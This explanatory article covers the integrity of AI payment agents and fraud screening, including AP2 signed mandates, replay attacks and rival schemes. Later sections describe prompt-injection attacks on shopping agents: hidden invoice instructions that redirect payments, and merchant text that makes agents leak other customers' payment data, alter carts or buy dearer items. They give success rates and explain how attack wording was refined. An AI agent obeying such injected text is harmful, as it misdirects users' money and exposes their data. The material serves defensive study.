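# Integrity and manipulation resistance of AI agents in payments and fraud screening

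## AI agents that pay and AI systems that screen payments

Two kinds of AI system now take part in everyday payments. A payment agent is an AI agent, usually built on a language model, that can start or complete a payment for a person or firm. A fraud-detection model is a statistical model that scores how likely each transaction is to be fraudulent, and banks use that score to decide which payments to stop. An attacker can manipulate either one without breaking cryptography or stealing a password. The agent reads text written by outsiders, some of which may be meant to change whom it pays. The fraud-detection model uses features of a transaction, such as its amount and timing, many of which the fraudster chooses.

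AI systems were screening payments long before AI agents could make them. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), traces screening to the 1980s, when American Express's Authorizer's Assistant applied if–then rules to credit authorisation. Fraudsters changed their methods faster than anyone could update the rules. In the 1990s payment firms turned to neural networks, which learn patterns from past transactions, in products such as the Falcon Fraud Manager. Analysis of the links between accounts and devices followed in the 2000s, and larger "deep" networks in the 2010s. Throughout those decades a person still started each payment, but AI agents can now do so themselves.

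### One payment, from instruction to settlement

In a £60 card purchase from an online shop, the payer is the cardholder, whose bank issued the card. The shop is the merchant, and it has a contract with a payment provider that accepts card payments on its behalf. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two sides and sets the rules that both follow.

The payer gives the instruction by pressing the pay button. The payer's bank then authenticates the payer, which means checking that the person giving the instruction is the cardholder, for instance by asking for a fingerprint in its app. Next, the payment provider sends a request through the network to the bank, which checks the balance, screens the request for fraud and approves or declines it, all within seconds. Settlement, the movement of money between the banks, usually follows a day or more later.

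Card firms use "authorisation" to mean the bank's approval of a payment. In payment law it means the payer's consent, and most of the hard questions about agents are about consent.

A bank transfer, the usual way to pay an invoice in the UK, involves fewer parties. The payer's bank sends the money to the payee's bank over an instant payment system, and it arrives within seconds. A card payment leaves a gap between approval and settlement, and the network's dispute rules let the payer's bank reclaim money from the merchant's side afterwards. An instant transfer is much harder to stop or reverse. Davidovic and Tourpe write that settlement systems execute instructions "with irrevocable legal finality". By the time the payer notices a mistake, the recipient may have moved the money through several other accounts. The payer's bank can ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left, but it cannot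 pull the payment back itself. Where the law makes a bank reimburse the victim, the bank bears the loss and the fraudster still has the money. A check can therefore prevent the loss only if it happens before settlement.

### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A fraud-detection model takes what the bank knows about a payment (the amount, the hour, the device, whether this account has paid this payee before) and returns a fraud score, say a number between 0 and 1. The bank sets a threshold, and a payment that scores above it becomes an alert, which is a transaction or case that screening has flagged for further action. The bank may then refuse the payment, hold it, call the customer or have an analyst look more closely. Visa's scoring system for transfers between bank accounts, one of the products that Davidovic and Tourpe describe, takes milliseconds to sort payments into those to approve, decline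 or flag.

The model can miss a fraud by scoring it below the threshold, or raise a false alarm by scoring a legitimate payment above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fraud through, and lowering it does the opposite. Because fraud is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught frauds. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At one threshold, the model catches 800 frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. That is 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alert in seven is a real fraud. If the bank raises the threshold until the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate payments, false alarms fall to 999, but the model might then catch only 600 frauds.

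Stopping every payment that looks slightly odd would cause too many false alarms, each of which tries a customer's patience or takes up an analyst's time. Every bank therefore sets a threshold for stopping payments and accepts that it will miss some fraud. An attacker only needs a payment that falls below that threshold. A screening agent is a language-model agent that investigates alerts, summarises cases or proposes detection rules. It can take over part of the analyst's work, but because it reads text, it can also be manipulated through that text, a weakness that a numerical score does not have.

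### What an agent is, and why text can steer it

A language model processes text as short units called tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which financial firms typically keep very low.

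An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. A tool is a function that ordinary software can run, such as opening a mailbox, looking up a supplier or submitting a payment. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done. Because the model only requests a payment and other software carries it out, a deterministic check can be placed between the two steps. This is a test run by ordinary code, whose result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

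AI agents can be manipulated because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part came from whom, and can train the model to give the user's words priority over a document's. Both measures help, but the marks are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. A well-built database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data in separate channels, so a customer's name can never run as a command.

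An agent that pays invoices cannot simply ignore what documents tell it to do, because an invoice supplies the amount, the due date and the account to pay. Whether "pay this account" is useful information or an attack depends on who wrote it and whether they had the right to, which may not be clear from the words alone. Prompt injection exploits this ambiguity by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Setting a low temperature does not prevent this, because an agent that falls for a given piece of text at that setting will tend to fall for it every time.

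Davidovic and Tourpe propose containing the problem by dividing the work into three layers. The agent interprets what the user wants and proposes a payment, a layer of fixed rules tests the proposal, and the settlement system executes only what passes. They present this as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems work this way. A deceived agent will still submit a well-formed request, so to be effective the rules must check it against something the attacker could not influence, such as a list of suppliers the agent cannot edit.

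### How far payment agents are in use

The use of AI agents to make purchases is growing very fast from almost nothing. In December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout*. Visa also predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the next holiday season, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Predicts Agentic Commerce Will Be Mainstream in 2026*.

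The payment processor Stripe counted $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is roughly 0.05% of Stripe's $40 billion total for the same shopping days in 2025. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions over the period.

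On the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, however, agents placed 197 times as many orders over the 2026 Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. At $218 each, Stripe's $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. Stripe is only one processor, so this does not disprove Visa's forecast, but the other processors would need far more orders for the forecast to come true.

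Forter also found that 80% of agent orders in the last week of November went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% went through commerce protocols, in which the shop's software hands the agent a checkout directly. Over half of that week's agent orders came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September and that buys through web pages. An agent that fills in web pages also reads whatever text they contain, so the shift creates more opportunities for prompt injection.

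Some larger published figures measure visits or searches rather than payments. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to American retail sites, measured in visits. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, cites the British department store John Lewis as saying that AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. People seem more willing to use AI for shopping tasks than to let it pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. All these figures concern consumers, not businesses that let an agent pay their suppliers, where a single payment can be much larger than a consumer's purchase.

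### What integrity means

A payment or screening decision has integrity when it matches what the rightful principal authorised, even if someone tries to change it. The principal is the person or firm the system acts for. A payment agent acts for the account holder, and a fraud-detection model acts for the bank, which has decided which kinds of payment to stop.

Integrity differs from confidentiality, which concerns who can see information. For example, an agent can keep a card number secret and still pay the wrong company.

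Manipulation resistance also differs from ordinary accuracy. An agent that misreads £90 as £900 pays an unauthorised sum, but the error is accidental, and its frequency on past invoices is a fair guide to its frequency on future ones. An attacker, however, looks for an input that makes the agent fail and then sends it again. An agent that handles 999 out of 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly may still pay the attacker every time, so high accuracy is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation.

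Criminals who use AI to deceive people pose a separate problem. According to RUSI, Report Fraud, the UK's national fraud reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as an enabler. In the familiar version, known as authorised push payment fraud, a cloned voice or a fluent message persuades a person to send money. The AI is the fraudster's tool, and the victim's own software may have worked correctly.

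The RUSI commentary describes a case in which an AI assistant pointed shoppers to scam sites but had no power to buy from them. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Next bought it, and its standalone website came down. Fraudsters then put up copycat sites to target shoppers still looking for the brand. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that some of these sites appeared when people asked ChatGPT for shopping help. Customers still decided whether to pay, but an assistant with the power to buy could have paid a copycat site without anyone reviewing the purchase.

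### The invoice case

RUSI describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices of less than £1,000 each. A fraudster emails the business an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details. The agent obeys and pays the fraudster's account, even though the owner never saw the payment request and did not fall for a phishing link.

Fraudsters have long sent businesses false notices of changed bank details. These notices have to convince a person, who can become suspicious and telephone the supplier. When the target is an AI agent, the part of the invoice meant to persuade it is hidden from the owner, who would see an ordinary invoice even if they opened it.

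Safeguards could act at several points along the payment. In the table, a mandate is a signed digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A trusted surface is a screen, not run by a language model, where the user sees and approves a mandate.

| Point in the payment | Possible safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | A filter for hidden text, or a model trained to disregard instructions in documents | The filter or model recognises this particular text |
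| The owner sets the agent's authority | A mandate that lists allowed payees | The owner limited the payees as well as the amount |
| The agent requests the payment | A deterministic check of the account number against supplier records | The records are correct, and the agent cannot change them |
| The owner approves | Confirmation on a trusted surface | The screen shows the new bank details, and the owner notices them |
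| The bank screens the transfer | A fraud-detection model | A small first payment to an unfamiliar account scores above the threshold |
| The money has arrived | A recall request or reimbursement | Money remains in the account, or the law covers the loss |

The bank is in a weak position here because the transfer comes from the customer's real account, through software the customer chose, for a sum the business often pays. Two speakers at an industry conference in June 2026 said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

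The £1,000 limit, the only safeguard the owner set, works as intended but does not stop the fraud. It caps the loss on each invoice, but ten false invoices for £900 each would still cost £9,000. The limit also does not restrict whom the agent may pay. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to select recipients, and finds the UK rules unclear on which one a customer consents to when setting up an agent. If the owner granted only the narrower authority, the payment fell outside it, and a few lines of ordinary code could have caught the mismatch. If the owner granted the wider discretion, or never specified, the code has nothing to compare the new account with.

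## What a signed payment authorisation proves

The owner in the invoice case set a spending limit but no list of payees. A mandate can record both, and its digital signature lets a merchant or bank check the record without having to trust the agent that delivers it. A payment system may need to know four things about an agent's request:

- which agent is acting
- which person or firm it is acting for
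- what limits that person or firm has set
- whether the purchase is what they wanted

A signature can help establish who the agent and principal are and what limits apply, but it cannot establish that the purchase is what the principal wanted. A mandate contains only the wishes that someone wrote into it, and people leave many out.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. Many of these checks use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

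A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key on particular data. Whether the key belongs to a given customer, and whether that customer read the data before approving it, depends on how companies issue and guard keys. Discussing stolen keys in *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) write that a valid signature "proves only that the relevant key was used".

### Roles and mandates in AP2

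Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open set of rules for purchases by agents. Version 0.1 mainly covered purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added full rules for purchases made while the user is away.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** is the payment agent. It finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
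- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a token, a stand-in for the card number, for a particular purchase.
- The **merchant** sets the price, signs the checkout and supplies the goods.
- The **merchant payment processor** takes the payment on the merchant's behalf.
- The **trusted surface** obtains the user's consent.

One company can fill several of these roles. A language model may run any of them except the trusted surface, but all verification must happen in ordinary code. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* gives the reason for this rule. It assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language-model agent as a potential attacker.

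AP2 uses a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money because the merchant and the credential provider need different information. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a later purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one specific checkout or payment.

| | Open form | Closed form | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Acceptable merchants and items | One cart that the merchant has signed | Merchant |
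| Payment Mandate | Limits such as a maximum amount and a list of payees | One amount to one payee from one payment method | Credential provider, payment processor and, where involved, card network |

This division also protects privacy, since the credential provider can approve a payment without seeing the shopping list. However, this means the provider cannot check the list.

Articles about AP2 v0.1 use different names for the mandates. An Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted before there was a cart, which the open Checkout and Payment Mandates now do together. A Cart Mandate recorded approval of a finished cart, as a closed Checkout Mandate does now. The Payment Mandate kept its name but gained an open form. These equivalents are rough, and FARIGATE, a third-party implementation of AP2, notes that the data format also differs.

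### Buying with the user present or absent

When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then has the mandates signed.
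4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with its current cart and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

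This adds little to an ordinary online purchase, and the specification says that a normal checkout page can often serve the same purpose when the user is present to confirm the payment.

Mandates matter more when the user is absent. Someone might ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes overnight if the price drops below $100. The agent drafts open mandates, the trusted surface displays the limits, and the user approves them before going to bed. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs a checkout as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends each verifier both the open mandate and the closed one, and the verifier checks that the purchase falls within the user's limits. A merchant that cannot tell whether it can meet the request may require the user to return and confirm.

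### Whose approval the signature represents

The "user's" signature on a mandate may be made with a key that belongs to the agent's provider. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. A merchant that trusts the issuer can accept mandates for many different agents. In the other, the agent's provider shows the user the limits on its own screen and signs with its own key. The sample open mandates use the second arrangement, so a merchant that accepts one is relying on the provider's claim that the user agreed.

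A signature shows what the user agreed to only if the screen accurately displayed what they were signing. If the trusted surface displays a $50 purchase while the user signs a mandate for $80, every later signature check will still succeed. Aviv and colleagues include this mismatch in their list of threats to AP2. An example in the documentation shows how it could arise. The agent sends the text for the confirmation screen and the content of the mandates as separate objects in one request. Both describe the same purchase, a $150 rabbit, but the trusted surface has to make sure that they agree, because the agent that wrote them may be under an attacker's influence.

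AP2 provides weaker evidence of which agent is acting. An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a merchant can tell that the agent now signing is the one the user authorised. The merchant cannot learn from the key alone which company built the agent or whether it has a good record. AP2 leaves that to the commerce protocol the agent and merchant are using.

### How AP2 prevents substitution and reuse

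AP2 links its documents together so that an attacker who obtains a genuine one cannot easily use it for something else.

**The checkout hash** ties the payment to the cart. The merchant signs the checkout, and the agent puts a hash of that signed checkout into both closed mandates. If an attacker copies a Payment Mandate for a pair of shoes and attaches it to a cart containing a laptop, the hashes will not match. The merchant must also compare the hash with the latest version of the cart, so that an approval for an earlier version fails.

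**The agent's key** ties an open mandate to one agent. A thief who finds an open mandate in a log file cannot spend against it, because only the holder of the agent's private key can sign a closed mandate that verifiers will accept. The key gives no protection if the agent has been compromised by a prompt injection, because the agent can still request signatures. AP2 therefore suggests keeping the key behind ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it.

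**The link to the parent mandate** is a hash of the open mandate, included in each closed mandate to tie it to the limits it relies on. Without this link, an attacker could present a $900 purchase that breaks the limits for one task alongside a more generous mandate that the user approved for another. AP2's reference constraint also ties the open Payment Mandate to its open Checkout Mandate, so that money approved for shoes cannot pay for a different shopping task.

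The agent can hide parts of an open mandate that are irrelevant to a purchase, such as the names of other acceptable shops. Hiding the shop it is using does not help it, because that shop must be among the revealed names. If a verifier does not recognise a type of limit, it must treat the check as failed.

After the purchase, the merchant and processor issue receipts containing hashes of the closed mandates. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hashes and reconstruct what each party received. The AP2 specification does not cover how long anyone has to keep these records or how an investigator obtains them.

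### One mandate and three checkouts

The documentation includes a sample in which a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from a shop called Demo Merchant for at most $200. The authorisation lasts an hour. Suppose the user also allows a second, invented shop, Shop B, and that both mandates list the two shops. The agent then tries three different checkouts:

| Checkout | Total | Result | Deciding check |
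|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Merchant, one pair | $199 | Passes | Amount, item and merchant are all within the limits |
| Shop B, one pair with $15 delivery | $214 | Credential provider rejects it | Amount range: 21,400 cents exceeds the maximum of 20,000 |
| Shop C, one pair | $149 | Credential provider rejects it | Allowed payees: Shop C is not on the list |

In both failures the credential provider withholds the payment token, so the shop cannot take the money. Shop C also fails the allowed-merchants check in the Checkout Mandate. But Shop C is responsible for running that check, and a fraudulent shop has no reason to reject its own sale. A user who wants to limit where the money goes therefore needs the list of allowed merchants in the Payment Mandate as well.

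Only the merchant checks the items against the Checkout Mandate, which requires exactly one pair of the named sneakers. Adding a pair of socks would break this rule even if the total stayed under $200. A dishonest shop on the approved list could ignore the rule and still receive a token for $199, because the credential provider sees the amount and the payee but not the goods. The signed records would then help the user in a dispute after the payment.

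Software can also misread an amount by confusing its units, even when the signature is valid. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, and its sample mandate gives $200 as 20000. But an example of the same limit elsewhere in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read this figure as cents would refuse anything costing more than a dollar. Reading 20000 as dollars would be much worse for the user, because it would raise the limit from $200 to $20,000.

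The $199 purchase passes every check, but the user may still be unhappy with it. Shop B might have had the same sneakers for $150, or Demo Merchant might refuse returns. None of the limits AP2 defines covers return terms or requires the best price, although developers can define new ones. An attacker can exploit what the mandate leaves out, or influence the agent while it drafts the limits. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent when someone has manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it.

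The invoice case shows another gap, in how AP2 identifies payees. It uses an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website, and a false invoice can leave all of these unchanged. A list of allowed payees would stop that fraud only if the credential provider, or whoever sends the money, also had a reliable record of which account belongs to the supplier. For card payments, the merchant's existing contract with its processor supplies that link, but for bank transfers someone has to create it.

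### Replay attacks

In a replay attack, the attacker submits a genuine authorisation a second time, or in a place it was not meant for. Replays also happen by accident. An agent that gets no reply to a payment request will often send it again, and the customer may pay twice.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) examined AP2 shortly before v0.2 came out and found two gaps. AP2 did not require verifiers to treat a mandate as used up after one payment, so a copy could work again until the mandate expired. It also did not strictly require them to confirm, at the moment of payment, that the mandate was meant for the merchant being paid, so an attacker could redirect a mandate between merchants that share a payment processor. The attacker could get a copy of the mandate from debugging logs, which may contain entire payment requests.

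Their remedy is a checking program that sits between the agent and the merchant. After verifying the signature and the expiry time, it runs two further tests:

- **A context test.** The program calculates a hash from the identifiers of the task, the agent and the merchant, together with the permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. A mandate redirected to another merchant produces a different hash.
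- **A single-use test.** Each mandate contains a nonce, a number that is valid only once. The program looks for the nonce in a register and adds it if it is new, in one indivisible operation. If these were separate steps, two copies arriving together could both pass before the program had recorded either.

Lan and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic with a mock merchant. A baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. The full program stopped all of them with no false alarms. The nonce alone caught repeated payments to the same merchant but missed redirected mandates, and the context test alone did the reverse. Checking took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second, and about two-thirds of the work was verifying the signature.

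The contrast between 0% and 100% follows almost directly from the design, because the baseline had no test that could detect a repeated or redirected mandate. The more useful findings are that the two tests cover different attacks and that neither slows payments much. The simulation cannot show how often replays happen in practice. The perfect score also depends on the register giving every part of the system the same answer, which is harder to achieve when a payment company runs many servers in different places.

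The program keeps each nonce for 60 seconds and rejects mandates older than that. This suits a closed mandate that an agent has just signed, but an open mandate may have to stay valid for hours while the agent waits for a price to fall. Lan and colleagues also say that their method cannot help when an attacker tricks a legitimate agent into obtaining and using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

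### What version 0.2 fixed

Version 0.2 deals with redirection quite thoroughly. A closed Payment Mandate names its payee and contains the checkout hash. The sample closed mandates also contain a nonce and name the party that should receive them.

The rules against repeated spending are looser. A shopping agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to, so preventing repeated spending depends largely on the agent following the rule. The security page assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. That may be a drafting error, since the same page requires developers to protect the receipts from the model, and the implementation advice recommends using ordinary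 code to guard the key.

In the sneaker example, a deceived agent could sign one closed mandate for $199 at Demo Merchant and another for $195 at Shop B. Each is under the $200 limit, but together they cost $394. A nonce does not prevent this, because each closed mandate has its own. The credential provider has to record that the agent has already spent against the *open* mandate. For mandates that the user wants the agent to use repeatedly, AP2 defines a budget limit that requires a running total.

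Aviv and colleagues analyse v0.2 and still list replay among the 48 threats they identify. They rate its severity as medium, scoring it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents work together and could spend against the same mandate at once.

They rate an attack that avoids the new protections as more serious. Before a purchase starts, the agent looks up which version of AP2 the merchant supports. An attacker who can interfere with that lookup may direct the agent to an address that closely resembles the official one but offers only v0.1. If the agent's software accepts an approximate match, the purchase goes ahead without the v0.2 defences, and all the remaining signature checks succeed. The remedy is for the software to require an exact match and abandon the purchase otherwise.

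Some data that affects a payment may also be unsigned. Under AP2, the trusted surface is meant to collect risk signals, which help the credential provider decide whether to ask for extra proof of identity. According to Aviv and colleagues, the shopping agent fills in these signals in Google's reference code, and nobody verifies where the values came from. A fraudster running their own agent with a stolen card could report a low risk and claim that the cardholder had already passed the extra check.

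Aviv and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on AP2 software they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test. The attacks show what AP2's rules permit if developers implement them carelessly. A wallet or card network may well add checks that AP2 leaves optional.

### What other schemes attest

AP2 concentrates on what the user authorised. Several other schemes start from a different question, and some could work alongside it.

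Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish agents it has approved from unknown bots. An approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa publishes. A valid signature does not prove that the agent's user wanted a particular purchase.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, builds on the tokens that card firms already use in place of card numbers. Mastercard registers an agent and issues it a token to use for a consenting cardholder, so the network and the bank can see that an agent made the payment, and which one.

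Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is much closer to AP2. A FIDO Alliance statement describes it as an AP2-compatible framework that lets users authorise and control what agents do on their behalf.

The card networks are also trying to agree on how to identify agents. In *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, Adams (2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing agent risk and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make on new clients. A common protocol could spare merchants from dealing with a separate register of agents for each network, but merchants who knew who ran an agent would still not know what a user had allowed it to buy.

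x402 is a payment method for software, named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, describes how it works. An agent requests something from a server, such as a piece of data. The server replies with code 402 and a price in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The agent signs a payment token and repeats its request with the token attached. A service called a facilitator checks the token and transfers the stablecoins, after which the server supplies the data. Stantchev cites an estimate of $600 million in annualised volume in early 2026.

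The signature in x402 shows that someone with the wallet's private key agreed to a payment. It does not identify the person behind the wallet or show what limits they set. Stantchev warns that an attacker could submit an intercepted token twice, because x402 has no nonce (a single-use number) at the application level. However, the usual method for paying in the stablecoin USDC includes a nonce in the signed transfer, and USDC's software will not process the same nonce twice. The risk of a second debit therefore depends on the agent's payment method.

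| Scheme | What it mainly attests |
|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, or a company vouching for the user, approved these limits, and the purchase falls within them |
| Verifiable Intent | The user authorised the agent's action |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The request comes from an agent that Visa recognises |
| Agent Pay | The payment token belongs to a registered agent acting for a cardholder |
| Know-your-agent protocol (in development) | Who the agent is |
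| x402 | The holder of the wallet's key agreed to this payment |

These schemes can be combined. One of AP2's code samples makes a purchase for an absent user, using AP2 mandates to record the authorisation and x402 to move the money.

### Who controls the standards now

Google has transferred AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association best known for passkeys, the password replacement built into phones and browsers (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its work on agents on 28 April, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as initial contributions. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group developing the payment specifications, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a separate group on agent authentication.

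Neither contribution is a finished FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, so the optional checks in v0.2 could still become compulsory. FStech's *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to develop open standards for agentic payments* reports that the alliance is concentrating on verifiable user instructions, agent authentication and delegation within limits that the user approves. These cover the principal, the agent and the limits, but not whether the user would have wanted the purchase.

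AP2 also protects only the purchases that use it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping through agents, includes AP2 as an optional extension. The August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates* activates the extension only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. Most agent orders in Forter's late-November figures went through shops' ordinary web pages, outside any commerce protocol. A shop receiving such an order has no AP2 mandate to check, though a signed web request of the kind Visa uses could still identify the agent that placed it.

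## How an agent's payment decision is manipulated before signing

AP2's checks begin once there is something to sign. By then the agent has read product descriptions, compared offers and chosen one, so an attacker who influences that choice doesn't need to forge anything.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes, and a shop lists two suitable pairs at $120 and $160. The description of the $160 pair falsely states that the maker has discontinued the $120 pair, so the agent picks the $160 pair. The merchant signs a checkout with the correct product and price, the mandates match the checkout, and every verifier accepts them, even though an attacker's false claim determined the agent's choice.

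Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, note that the signed record doesn't show whether the user wanted that product or the seller's text steered the agent to it. A $130 maximum would have ruled out the more expensive shoes, if someone had set one. AP2's published code includes two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users fills in a maximum amount and a list of payees, while the one for users who are present leaves the limits empty and relies mainly on the user to check the cart.

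Before a cart exists, the agent asks the credential provider for a list of the user's payment methods. No mandate covers that request, so the limits do not apply to it.

### Instructions, false claims and corrupted channels

An attacker can reach the agent's decision by three routes:

- An injected instruction is the usual form of prompt injection. Hidden text in a product description might tell the agent to rank that product first.
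- A false factual claim contains no command. It gives the agent a wrong premise, such as the discontinued shoe, and the agent's own reasoning does the rest.
- A corrupted tool or message reaches the agent through software it relies on. A price-quote tool might return a misleading figure, or another agent might pass on a request that began with an attacker.

A single attack can use more than one of these.

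### Why refusal training misses a false claim

Developers can train a model to ignore commands embedded in data by showing it documents that contain injected commands and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Louck and colleagues cite Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to reject injected instructions. Such a model learns to detect text that gives it instructions.

A false claim about stock gives no such signal. A seller who really had stopped stocking a shoe would use the same words as a seller who was lying, so an agent cannot tell the two apart by reading the wording more closely. It would have to check the claim against a source the seller does not control, such as the manufacturer's catalogue or another shop's listing. The agent also cannot ignore all claims by merchants, because it needs them for sizes, prices and delivery dates.

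### The first attacks on an AP2 shopping agent

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2 that Louck and colleagues know of. Debi and colleagues built a working shopping system from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it the single task of finding basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks.

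Without an attack, no irrelevant product reached the top of the ranking. When a product description contained an instruction to favour that product, it came first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request, such as by ignoring a preferred brand. In the other four, the promoted shoes partly matched the request, so the instruction's effect is less clear.

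In the other attack, the user typed messages meant to extract another customer's data. The system disclosed such data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more.

This is a small study of one task and one model. With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval is 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and 6% to 51% for the data leak. The paper reports ten trials without an attack as a benign baseline, although Louck and colleagues criticise it for having none. A more important limit is that the study counted a first-place ranking as success, even though the user still had to approve the cart before payment.

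### Three attacks on version 0.2

Louck and colleagues ran the AP2 v0.2 sample code unmodified, with an honest user and a dishonest merchant, and tried three kinds of attack. The merchant controlled the text and order of its own listings and the contents of any cart it signed, but not the user's request, the user's wallet or the language model.

| Attack | What the merchant's text does | What counts as success | Model | Result |
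|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | The agent's request names another customer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the cart | The signed cart has an unlisted item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim about stock or about which product replaced which | The agent recommends the dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

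AP2's sample agents use the older of these two models by default. The three rates can't be used to rank the attacks because they don't all come from the same model. On the older model, the false claim worked only 23.3% of the time.

The researchers also improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds, keeping the model and the scoring unchanged. The credential attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the cart attack's from 14% to 34% to 56%. The headline rates therefore describe a persistent attacker facing an undefended agent, and a first attempt would succeed less often. But the sample code is public, so a dishonest seller could easily practise on a private copy before changing a real listing.

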